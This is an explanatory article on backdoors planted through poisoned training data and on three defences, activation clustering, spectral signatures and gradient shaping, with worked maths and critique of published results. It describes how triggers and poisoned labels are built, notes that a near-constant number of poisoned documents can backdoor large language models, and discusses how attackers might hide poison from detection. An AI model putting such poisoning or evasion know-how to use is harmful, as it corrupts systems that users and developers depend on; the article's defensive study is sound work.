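# Activation clustering, spectral signatures and gradient shaping as defences against poisoned training data and backdoors

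## What is a backdoor planted through training data, and what could give it away?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and gradient shaping are three defences for machine-learning models whose training data an attacker may have tampered with. These models learn from examples, usually pairs of an input and a label, so anyone who can add or alter examples can influence what the model learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers from 15 years of research, defines poisoning as manipulating the training data to compromise the model's performance at test time. Opportunities for poisoning are common because organisations train models on data whose creation they don't control. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives crowdsourced labels, online reviews, tweets and customer records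 as examples.

An attacker can use this influence over the training data to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs.

### The stop sign

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started from a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, with a dataset of 8,612 images. They pasted a small sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs, labelled those images as speed-limit signs and trained on the mixture. The resulting model still recognised most ordinary stop signs, but it read stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The effect carried over to the street. Gu and colleagues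 stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

Here the sticker is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, which is the true class of a triggered input, and speed-limit signs are the target class, which the attacker wants the model to output. Each stickered and relabelled training image is a poisoned example. A trigger can be almost anything the model can detect, such as a single bright pixel, a pair of glasses for a face-recognition system, or the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a film review, which Chen and colleagues used in a text experiment.

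Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at test time to fool a model trained on untampered data. An adversarial alteration has to suit the particular model or input. A backdoor attacker can choose any convenient alteration, such as a sticker, but needs access to the training data to make the model learn it.

Two quantities describe how large such an attack is and how well it works. The poisoned share, ε, is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, counted within the target class:

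$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{poisoned examples with the target label}}{\text{all training examples with the target label}}$$

Many papers report poisoned images as a fraction of the whole training set rather than of the target class, and the two fractions can differ widely. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses separate symbols for them. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. Its smaller attacks used 250 poisoned images, about 5% of the target class but only about 0.5% of the whole set.

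The amount of poison an attacker needs varies widely. When Chen and colleagues repeated the stop-sign attack on a different set of traffic-sign images, they could plant the backdoor with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, but failed at 10% or less. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack, with glasses as the trigger, that succeeded with roughly one poisoned image per 10,000 in the whole training set. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across that range. If so, the share needed falls about fortyfold from the smallest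 dataset to the largest.

The attack success rate is the fraction of attacked test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. In the stop sign example, it is measured by pasting the sticker onto test images of stop signs and counting how many the model classifies as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues measured 90.3% with a yellow square as the sticker, 93.7% with a picture of a flower and 94.2% with a picture of a bomb.

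### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. None of those examples carries the sticker, since only the attacker knows that it matters, so the test doesn't measure how the model responds to it. A version of the sign model trained on unpoisoned data scored 90.0% on clean images, while the backdoored versions scored 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower).

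With the bomb sticker, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, from 88.3% to 76.3%, though the average of 87.1% partly hides this drop. A developer might have noticed a problem by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, but without that comparison, 87.1% would look like the model's normal accuracy. There was even less to notice in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tran and colleagues, where the backdoored models scored about 92–93% on clean images, the same as a model trained on clean data.

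A model can learn a false rule with little effect on the true ones. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two networks side by side, one that reads signs and one that only checks for the sticker, and a final stage in which the sticker-checker can override the sign-reader. The attacker cannot add a second network to the victim's model, but training on the mix of clean and poisoned data can produce parameters that do both jobs in one network. The sticker-checking part then has no effect on clean inputs.

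Further training on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded the model might do. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than a comparison model built from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was in the picture, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, while the comparison model scored 70.2%.

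### Other goals, and poison with correct labels

Not all poisoning aims at a backdoor. Some attackers only want to make the model worse, and one crude method is to flip the labels of some training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) calls this indiscriminate poisoning. An ordinary accuracy test will show the damage, though not necessarily its cause. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of a dog that should come out as a fish. Overall accuracy hardly changes, and the attacker does not have to alter the photograph at test time. A backdoor triggered by a sticker works on more or less any stop sign, but someone has to put the sticker on the sign. NIST, the American standards institute, also treats these as separate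 kinds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which lists availability poisoning (its name for attacks on overall performance), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning.

These distinctions affect which attacks the evidence for each defence covers. Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on backdoors, and Tran and colleagues did the same for spectral signatures. Hong and colleagues examined the gradients of backdoor-style poison, but in their main experiments they tested gradient shaping against indiscriminate and targeted poisoning.

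Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are wrong. Anyone who looks at a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" can tell that it is mislabelled. Guo and colleagues therefore expect mislabelled poison to fail against a defender who inspects the training set, unless there is so little of it that it goes unnoticed. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct. The attacker would put the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs, leave their labels alone and hope that the model learns to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed limit. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes an early attack of this kind on convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. Targeted poisoning can also be clean-label. The attacker alters a photograph of a fish so slightly that people still see a fish, but the network's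 internal description of it moves close to that of the chosen dog.

### Who controls what

In the original stop-sign experiment, the attacker ran the training. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, and such a firm can change the learning procedure or even set the parameters by hand. All three defences assume a weaker attacker who only supplies data, such as a dishonest crowdworker or data curator, or anyone else whose material ends up in the training set. This attacker may choose the labels, and may know the model's architecture and training algorithm in detail, but cannot interfere with the training run or the finished model.

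The defender has the whole dataset, trains the model, can inspect its internals and can retrain it. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or whether any of the data is poisoned. The defender also does not need a verified clean dataset for comparison, which Chen and colleagues stress as an advantage over earlier defences. These conditions do not hold in federated learning, where many clients train on data they keep to themselves and send a central server only changes to the model.

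### Two places to look

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations. The representation of an input is the vector of activations that a late hidden layer produces for it. In a handwritten-digit network that Gu and colleagues also attacked, the last hidden layer produces 512 numbers, and the output layer picks a digit using only those numbers. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while later layers tend to respond to features that help distinguish the classes. A representation can be thought of as a point in space, where inputs that the network handles similarly lie near one another.

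One place where poison may leave a trace is in the activations of the network's late layers. After training, the network labels both a clean speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign "speed limit", but it detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first and those of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. Chen and colleagues expect this difference to show in the late activations. Tran and colleagues add that it might be large, because the sticker is by itself a strong clue to the label, so training should amplify whatever part of the representation registers it. Gu and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2017, when they saw that groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored sign model became active only when the trigger was present. However, training isn't guaranteed to produce a clear difference, and an attacker who knows about it can try to remove it.

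The other place is the training process itself. For each example, a loss function measures how wrong the model's current output is. The gradient of that loss is a vector with one entry for each parameter of the model, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on this example would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training takes the gradients of a batch of *m* examples, averages them and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

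$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, and *L* for the loss of the model *f* on input *x* with label *y*. Each term in the sum is a per-example gradient, whose length and direction determine how strongly and which way the example moves the model.

Suppose a model that already recognises stop signs is trained further on a dataset that now contains poison. Clean stop signs produce little loss and therefore short gradients. A stop sign with a sticker on it, labelled "speed limit", produces a large loss and a long gradient, which would change the model in a direction that conflicts with what it has learned about stop signs. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in pictures of clothing. They put a white square in the corner of some images, labelled them "coat", added them to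 the clean data as 1% of its size and retrained a network that had already learned the clean images. Early in retraining, the poisoned gradients differed clearly in length from the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned the square. Gradients therefore reveal the backdoor most clearly while the model is still learning it, whereas the trace in the representations appears only once the model has learned it.

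In activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the model's representations of all the examples in a class and splits them into two groups. If one group looks poisoned, the defender removes or relabels those examples and trains again.

Spectral signatures, from Tran and colleagues, also works on the representations one class at a time. But it finds the direction in which they vary most and scores each example by how far out it lies in that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch.

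Hong and colleagues proposed gradient shaping, which is applied during training to reduce the differences in length and direction between poisoned and clean gradients. They tested a version that uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a privacy technique that caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures pick out suspicious training examples, which the defender can then inspect. A batch of stop signs with stickers, all labelled as speed limits, is good evidence of an attack. Gradient shaping reduces the influence of poisoned images without identifying them, so they stay in the dataset and the defender may never learn they were there. Hong and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, because poison can work even when it closely resembles clean data, and any rule for picking it out has to assume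 something about the attack.

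## How does activation clustering separate poisoned from clean examples?

Activation clustering assumes that, within a single class, poisoned and clean examples lie apart in representation space. Researchers call this assumption latent separability.

Chen and colleagues argue that poisoned and clean examples should separate in a model's late layers. To pass ordinary testing, a backdoored model must still distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs, so it has to represent them differently in those layers. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still mostly a stop sign, so its representation should lie near those of other stop signs, whatever its label. Clean speed-limit signs should stay closer together, since training doesn't require the model to distinguish between them.

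This argument depends on how the attacker made the poison. It works for images from one class labelled as another, but it gives much less reason to expect a gap between poisoned and clean activations when the poisoned images really belong to the target class, as in a clean-label attack.

### From training data to two clusters

Chen and colleagues poisoned three datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up, with nine becoming zero. In LISA, a set of traffic signs cut from video filmed in a moving car, they repeated the stop-sign attack with a picture of a Post-it note as the trigger. In a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, they added the "travelerthehorse" signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. In each case they added the poisoned examples to the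 clean ones and checked that the trained model had learned the backdoor.

The defender first trains a network on the whole untrusted dataset, including the poisoned examples, so that the network learns the trigger. The defender then runs every training example through the trained network and records the last hidden layer's activations. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues detected poison better when they used that layer alone. They suggest that the low-level features in earlier layers have little to do with the poison and mainly add noise.

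Next the defender groups the activations by label and handles each group separately. (The pseudocode groups examples by the class the network predicts, while the accompanying text groups them by their given label. For a network that has learned its training data well, the difference is small.)

A last hidden layer can have hundreds of activations, and distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because near and far points become about equally distant. So the defender compresses each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds directions in which the data vary as independently of one another as possible. Chen and colleagues found it more effective here than principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Using six or fourteen components instead of ten gave roughly the same results.

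Finally the defender splits each class in two with k-means, a clustering algorithm in which *k* is the number of clusters, here set to 2. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the assignments settle. The goal is to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\ \sum_{z \in C_j} \lVert z-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

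Here *z* is a compressed representation, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two clusters, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centres. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering algorithms (DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation) and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy.

Nothing in that sum refers to poison. K-means separates poisoned from clean examples only if doing so shrinks the sum more than any other cut would, and a rough calculation gives an idea of when that happens. Take a class of *n* examples with a poisoned share ε, and let *D* be the distance between the centre of the poisoned examples and the centre of the clean ones. Splitting off the poison reduces the sum by about *n*ε(1 − ε)*D*². The main rival is a cut through the middle of the clean examples, across the direction in which they vary most. If they follow a bell curve in that direction with standard deviation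 σ, and the poison lies off in some other direction, that cut reduces the sum by about 0.64*n*(1 − ε)σ². The poison therefore gets its own cluster when

$$D > \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

The gap between poisoned and clean examples has to be about 2.5 standard deviations when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 8 when 1% is. Real representations are messier, but a small amount of poison still has to stand out much more than a large amount.

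### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

K-means with *k* = 2 always returns two clusters, even when the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether either cluster is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this: exclusionary reclassification, relative size and the silhouette score. They applied all three to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. In the table below, "7+" is a class they made by merging sevens, eights and nines. Poison made up 15% of the target class in most cases, 30% for the LISA warning signs and about 9% for the film reviews.

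| Class | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean | Smaller cluster's share of the class, poisoned / clean | Silhouette score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| MNIST 1 | 0 / 8.92 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| MNIST 3 | 0.01 / 6.49 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| MNIST 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
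| MNIST 5 | 0 / 9.4 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 |
| MNIST 7+ | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| LISA speed limit | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| LISA warning | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

**Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender removes the suspect cluster from the training set, trains a new model on the rest and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the cluster held nearly all the poison, the new model has had almost no chance to learn the trigger. It should then classify a nine with inverted pixels as a nine, even though the label on the image is "zero". Clean zeros should still come back as zeros. The score is

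$$\frac{l}{p}$$

where *l* is the number of removed examples that the new model assigns to their given label, and *p* is the number it assigns to the most common other class. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1, which a defender can adjust. Below the threshold the cluster counts as poison, and the most common other class is taken to be the source class.

For the poisoned version of MNIST 0, the new model classified 1% of the removed cluster as zeros and 90% as nines, so the score, which is the ratio of the two, was about 0.01. In the clean version it classified 96% as zeros, and the score was 15.18. All ten poisoned classes scored 0.13 or less and all ten clean classes scored 3.54 or more, so the threshold of 1 separated the two groups without error.

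Some of the printed scores don't match the percentages beside them. If 96% of the removed zeros were reclassified as zeros, at most 4% can have been reclassified as any one other digit, so the score, which is the ratio of the two, should be at least 24. For the poisoned speed-limit signs, 0% were reclassified under their label and 45% as stop signs, which would give a score near zero rather than the printed 0.13. Chen and colleagues don't explain the mismatches. The percentages still support the verdicts. In every poisoned case, at most 5% of the removed cluster was reclassified under its label and at least 45% as the source class, while in every clean case more than half was reclassified under its label.

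Chen and colleagues conclude that exclusionary reclassification is the best of the three tests for automatic use. It also takes the most computation, because the defender has to train another model to check a suspect cluster. The test relies on the poisoned examples having wrong labels. With clean-label poison, the new model would tend to predict the labels the examples already have, and the test would clear the cluster. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which describes a clean-label backdoor attack on malware classifiers, leaves this test out of its evaluation for that reason.

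The relative size test needs no retraining. K-means put the poison in a different cluster from the clean data more than 99% of the time, so a class with 15% poison split about 15 to 85. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class can therefore treat any cluster at or below that share as poison.

It is hard to choose a cutoff for the share of a class below which a cluster counts as poisoned. Clean fours and the clean 7+ class split 30 to 70, while the heavily poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71. Only a cutoff between 29% and 30% would classify all twenty cases correctly, and a defender can't know that in advance. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the implementation treats any cluster with less than 35% of its class as poisoned, which would raise false alarms on the clean fours and the clean 7+ class.

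The size test also relies on poisoned examples being a minority of their class, which an attacker can prevent. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, applied the 35% cutoff to a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the target class was poisoned. The test flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered test images.

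**Silhouette score.** This is a general measure of how well a set of clusters fits the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points in the other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the class is the average over all its points. The documentation of scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the range as −1 to 1, with values near 0 for clusters that overlap. A point that lies on average 4 units from its own cluster and 5 from the other has a silhouette of 0.2.

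Two clusters should fit a poisoned class better than a clean one, so a high score suggests poison. The defender then treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, which again assumes that poison makes up less than half of the class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but prefer to base it on the scores of a trusted clean dataset if the defender has one.

The paper's results give only weak support for the test. It reports that poisoned classes scored consistently higher than the same classes when clean, but the LISA warning class scored 0.09 in both versions, so no threshold could separate them, even with a trusted clean dataset. Other scores overlap. Poisoned twos scored 0.10, below the 0.11 of three clean classes. A threshold of 0.12 would raise no false alarms in the table but would miss two of the ten poisoned classes, and 0.15 would miss at least three.

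K-means separated poisoned from clean warning signs perfectly, but the silhouette score did not reflect this. One likely reason is the variety of the class, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights. If clean warning signs lie far from one another, *a* is large for most of the class and the score stays low, even when the poison is cleanly separated into its own cluster. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, another standard way of comparing one cluster with two, and found it largely unsuccessful.

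### Looking inside a cluster

The tests are meant to alert a person, who can then check the cluster before deleting anything. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the pictures in a cluster and laying them out as a mosaic, or averaging them into a single picture. The mosaic for one cluster labelled "speed limit" consisted of stop signs with Post-it notes on them. The average image for one cluster labelled "zero" was recognisably a nine.

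Activation clustering split the film reviews labelled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479. These were too many to read at a glance, so the researchers summarised each cluster with a topic model, which lists groups of words that tend to occur together. The larger cluster's words included "bad", "dull", "never" and "point", along with "good", which also appears in negative reviews. In the smaller cluster they included "good", "fun" and "funny", an unusual mix for negative reviews, and the planted signature was the top word in both of its topics. One review in that cluster read "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse".

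The 479 poisoned reviews make up 9.1% of the class. Chen and colleagues describe the class as 10% poisoned, which fits if they divided by the 4,798 clean reviews rather than by the total.

Chen and colleagues released their code in an open-source IBM library that supports this kind of inspection. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper that documents the library, describes a viewer that displays the images in each cluster. In its example, one cluster of images labelled "five" consists of fours with a small dot in the bottom right corner. The paper also lists automatic tests based on the clusters' relative size, the distance between them and how tightly each one holds together. It does not mention exclusionary reclassification, the test that had worked best, so users of the library may well be relying on one of the weaker tests.

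### How well it separated the poison

Chen and colleagues report two measures of how well the method picked out poisoned examples. Accuracy is the fraction of examples, poisoned or clean, that it sorted correctly. This can mislead when poison is rare, because a defender who called everything clean would score 90% on a class with 10% poison. The F1 score avoids the problem by combining precision, the fraction of flagged examples that are poison, with recall, the fraction of the poison that gets flagged:

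$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On MNIST with 10% poison, activation clustering reached 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. No digit fell below 99.8% on either measure, and results with 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical. Both measures were 100% on the traffic signs, with 15% and 33% poison, and on the film reviews. These figures come from the full procedure, which uses exclusionary reclassification to identify the poisoned cluster.

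Chen and colleagues tested whether poisoned images could be separated by appearance alone, without the network, by applying the same compression and clustering to raw MNIST pixels. With 10% poison, this gave 58.6% accuracy, which is worse than calling every image clean, and an F1 score of 15.8%. For four of the ten digits, the F1 score was below 1%. K-means was presumably splitting the images by features more obvious than a few inverted pixels, such as slant or stroke width. With 33% poison, the raw pixels gave much better results, at 90.8% accuracy and 86.4% F1, but these were still well below the results from activations. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only on MNIST.

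When poison is scarce, separating poisoned examples from clean ones depends mostly on the trained network. It has learned to distinguish fours from fives and to ignore much of the variation among fives, and k-means relies on both.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the method fails when a class has natural subgroups or when the poison comes from several source classes. In the first case, the clusters might follow the subgroups instead of separating poison from clean data. In the second, k-means might separate one kind of poison from another and leave some of it with the clean data. They used the merged 7+ class as the source of the poison in some experiments and as the target in others. In the hardest experiment, the target class contained clean sevens, eights and nines together with poisoned fours, fives and sixes. Accuracy was 99.9% and F1 was 99.68%, the lowest figures in this set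 of experiments. In a similar test on traffic signs, they labelled both stop signs and speed-limit signs as warnings, and accuracy and F1 were both 100%.

A plot of the 7+ class supports their explanation of why the method works. The poisoned fours, fives and sixes lay together, close to the clean examples of those digits. The clean sevens, eights and nines were much less clearly separated from one another, which makes sense because they shared a label, so the network was never trained to tell them apart.

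The results are strong, but they cover a narrow range of attacks. Every trigger was a fixed addition (a corner pattern, a Post-it note or a signature), and every poisoned example had a wrong label. The poison also made up roughly 10% or more of the target class. Some backdoors need far less, and the calculation above suggests that such small amounts would be harder to isolate with k-means. The tests also provide little evidence about large models. The digit classifier, for example, had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

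### Repairing the model

Finding the poisoned examples doesn't remove the backdoor from the model. The defender could delete them and retrain from scratch, but Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, in which the defender corrects the labels and continues training the existing model on the poisoned examples. Exclusionary reclassification has already suggested a source class, so the defender doesn't have to work out the correct labels by hand. Training on the relabelled images directly teaches the model to classify a nine with inverted pixels in the corner as a nine.

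They tested this repair on an MNIST model trained with 33% poison. Before the repair, the error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered test images was between 31% and 35% for every digit, about what one would expect if a third of the images carried the trigger and the model misread nearly all of them. After the repair, no digit had an error rate above 1.6%, and two had no errors. The repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, on only the relabelled examples, compared with 80 epochs on the full dataset for training from scratch.

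Relabelling depends on identifying the source class correctly. This was easy for digits, where the new model assigned at least 90% of each removed cluster to the source class. It is less certain for the LISA speed-limit signs, where the model assigned 45% to the source class. Chen and colleagues did not report a repair on that dataset.

### Could an attacker hide the poison?

To evade activation clustering, an attacker would want poisoned stop signs to produce activations like those of speed-limit signs. Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard for someone who controls only the data. The attacker doesn't choose the network's architecture or training settings, so the poisoned images have to produce suitable activations whatever the defender chooses. The attacker could use the techniques behind adversarial examples to alter each poisoned image until it produces the desired activations in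 a network. But the model might then memorise those altered images instead of learning a trigger that works on new ones. To make the attack work reliably, the attacker would have to alter each input in a similar way at test time, which is less convenient than using a simple trigger such as a Post-it note.

They claim only that there is no obvious way around the defence "at a first glance", and they call for further work. Their argument covers one kind of disguise, in which the attacker computes a special alteration for each image. Later attackers found other disguises, and some triggers make poisoned images hard to separate without any disguise. Guo and colleagues describe experiments on CIFAR-10 in which the trigger was a single altered pixel, and k-means could not separate the poisoned images well from the clean ones.

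## How do spectral signatures separate poisoned from clean examples?

A single altered pixel can defeat k-means, and Tran and colleagues used triggers of about that size. Their method also relies on latent separability, but it finds the direction in which a class varies most instead of splitting the class in two.

### Two clouds and the direction between them

In a poisoned dataset, the representation of each training image labelled "bird" can be treated as a point. The clean birds form one cloud of points, and the poisoned images, such as planes with one altered pixel, form a second, smaller cloud. Let Δ be the vector from the centre of the clean cloud to the centre of the poisoned one.

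Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For points in many dimensions, it depends on the direction. A cigar-shaped cloud has a large variance along its length and a small one across it. The covariance matrix, Σ, gives the variance in every direction. Along a vector *u* of length 1, the variance is *u*ᵀΣ*u*.

In a poisoned class, the variance along *u* comes partly from the spread within each cloud and partly from the distance between the two centres. Let *g* be that distance as measured along *u*, and ε the poisoned share. The mean of the whole class lies ε*g* from the clean centre and (1 − ε)*g* from the poisoned centre, so the distance between the centres contributes

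$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon g)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)g\big)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)g^2$$

The same result for all directions together is

$$\Sigma_{\text{class}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds the most variance along Δ and none at right angles to it. Suppose both clouds have a variance of 1 in every direction and their centres are 10 units apart. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the gap adds 9 to the variance along Δ, for a total of 10. With 1% poison, it adds only about 1, for a total of about 2. That is still the largest variance in the class, but real clouds vary more in some directions than in others. If the clean birds had a variance of 3 in some other direction, the direction of greatest variance would mostly reflect differences among birds.

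The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, also known as the first principal component. A defender can find it without computing the covariance matrix by subtracting the class mean from every representation, stacking the results as the rows of a matrix *M* and taking the singular value decomposition of *M*. The decomposition lists directions in order of how much of the variation they account for, and the first is the top right singular vector, *v*. The eigenvalues of a matrix are its spectrum, hence the name "spectral signature" for the mark that poison leaves in the spectrum.

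### From representations to a cleaned dataset

The defender trains a network and collects the representations as in activation clustering. For each class, the defender computes the mean representation and the direction *v*, and gives example *i* the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where *r*ᵢ is the example's representation and *r̄* is the class mean. Squaring means that it doesn't matter on which side of the mean the example lies.

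The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples from the class, taking out 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they think an attacker could have added. For example, if they think the attacker could have added at most 250 poisoned images, they remove 375. Since the target class is unknown, the defender does this in every class, which throws away many clean examples. Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

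The algorithm needs no clustering and no test for whether a cluster is poisoned. But the defender can't learn from it whether there was an attack, because it removes the same number of examples from a clean class as from a poisoned one. The defender also has to supply an upper limit on the amount of poison, which is hard to know in practice.

The defender must also choose which layer's representations to use. Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image network built from blocks called residual units, and took the representations from the second-to-last unit. The method worked on many of the later layers, and they reported this one because it removed the most poison on average. They could compare layers this way because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know that, and would have to rely on their choice.

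### How large the gap has to be

Tran and colleagues define when the top direction is good enough. Clean and poisoned examples are ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold *t* such that

$$\Pr_{\text{clean}}\big[\,|(r-\bar r)\cdot v| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{\text{poison}}\big[\,|(r-\bar r)\cdot v| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon$$

Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above the threshold, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie below it.

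"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" describes removal as essentially guaranteed to catch all the poison when this definition is met, but the definition alone guarantees less. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, ε is 4.8%, and the definition allows up to 238 clean images beyond the threshold. If those had the highest scores, removing the 375 highest-scoring images would take out only 137 of the poisoned ones. Real data are rarely that unfavourable, and the experiments below had much better results.

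Their main theoretical result is a condition that is sufficient for separability. If neither cloud has a variance above σ² in any direction, the condition is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

| Poisoned share of the class | Gap that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |

The proof has three steps. The first uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Along a given direction, at most a fraction σ²/*t*² of a cloud can lie more than *t* from its centre. Setting *t* to σ/√ε makes that fraction ε, so along any direction, all but a fraction ε of each cloud lies within σ/√ε of its own centre.

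The second step works out which directions separate the clouds. If the centres are a distance *g* apart along some direction, the clean cloud extends to at most ε*g* + σ/√ε from the class mean, leaving aside its few outliers. The poisoned cloud begins no closer than (1 − ε)*g* − σ/√ε. A threshold fits between them if

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,g \ge \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

When ε is small, this means that *g* has to be slightly more than 2σ/√ε.

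The third step shows that the top direction *v* meets this requirement. By definition, the variance along *v* is at least as large as the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² because of the gap. Spread within the clouds can supply at most σ² of the variance along *v*, so the gap has to supply the rest:

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,g^2$$

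*g* is the distance between the centres along *v*. When ε is small, substituting 6σ²/ε for ‖Δ‖² gives a distance of at least about 2.2σ/√ε, which is enough to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

This version of the arithmetic works with the constant 6 for poisoned shares up to about 5%. At 10% it needs a constant of about 7.4, which raises the required gap from 7.7σ to 8.6σ. The difference hardly matters, since Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them. The scaling matters more. The required gap grows as 1/√ε, so if an attacker uses a hundredth of the poison, the gap must be ten times as large to meet the condition. The rough k-means calculation in the previous section had the same scaling and a smaller constant, but it assumed bell-shaped clouds, while this condition covers clouds of any shape.

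### Does real data meet the condition?

The condition describes ideal distributions, but a defender has only a limited number of examples. Tran and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, which raises the constant from 6 to 10 and needs a number of examples *n* on the order of *d* log(*n*)/ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions. In a CIFAR-10 network of this design, a late representation has 4,096 dimensions. With 5% poison, the formula gives roughly 700,000 examples, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 examples, so the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will work in these experiments.

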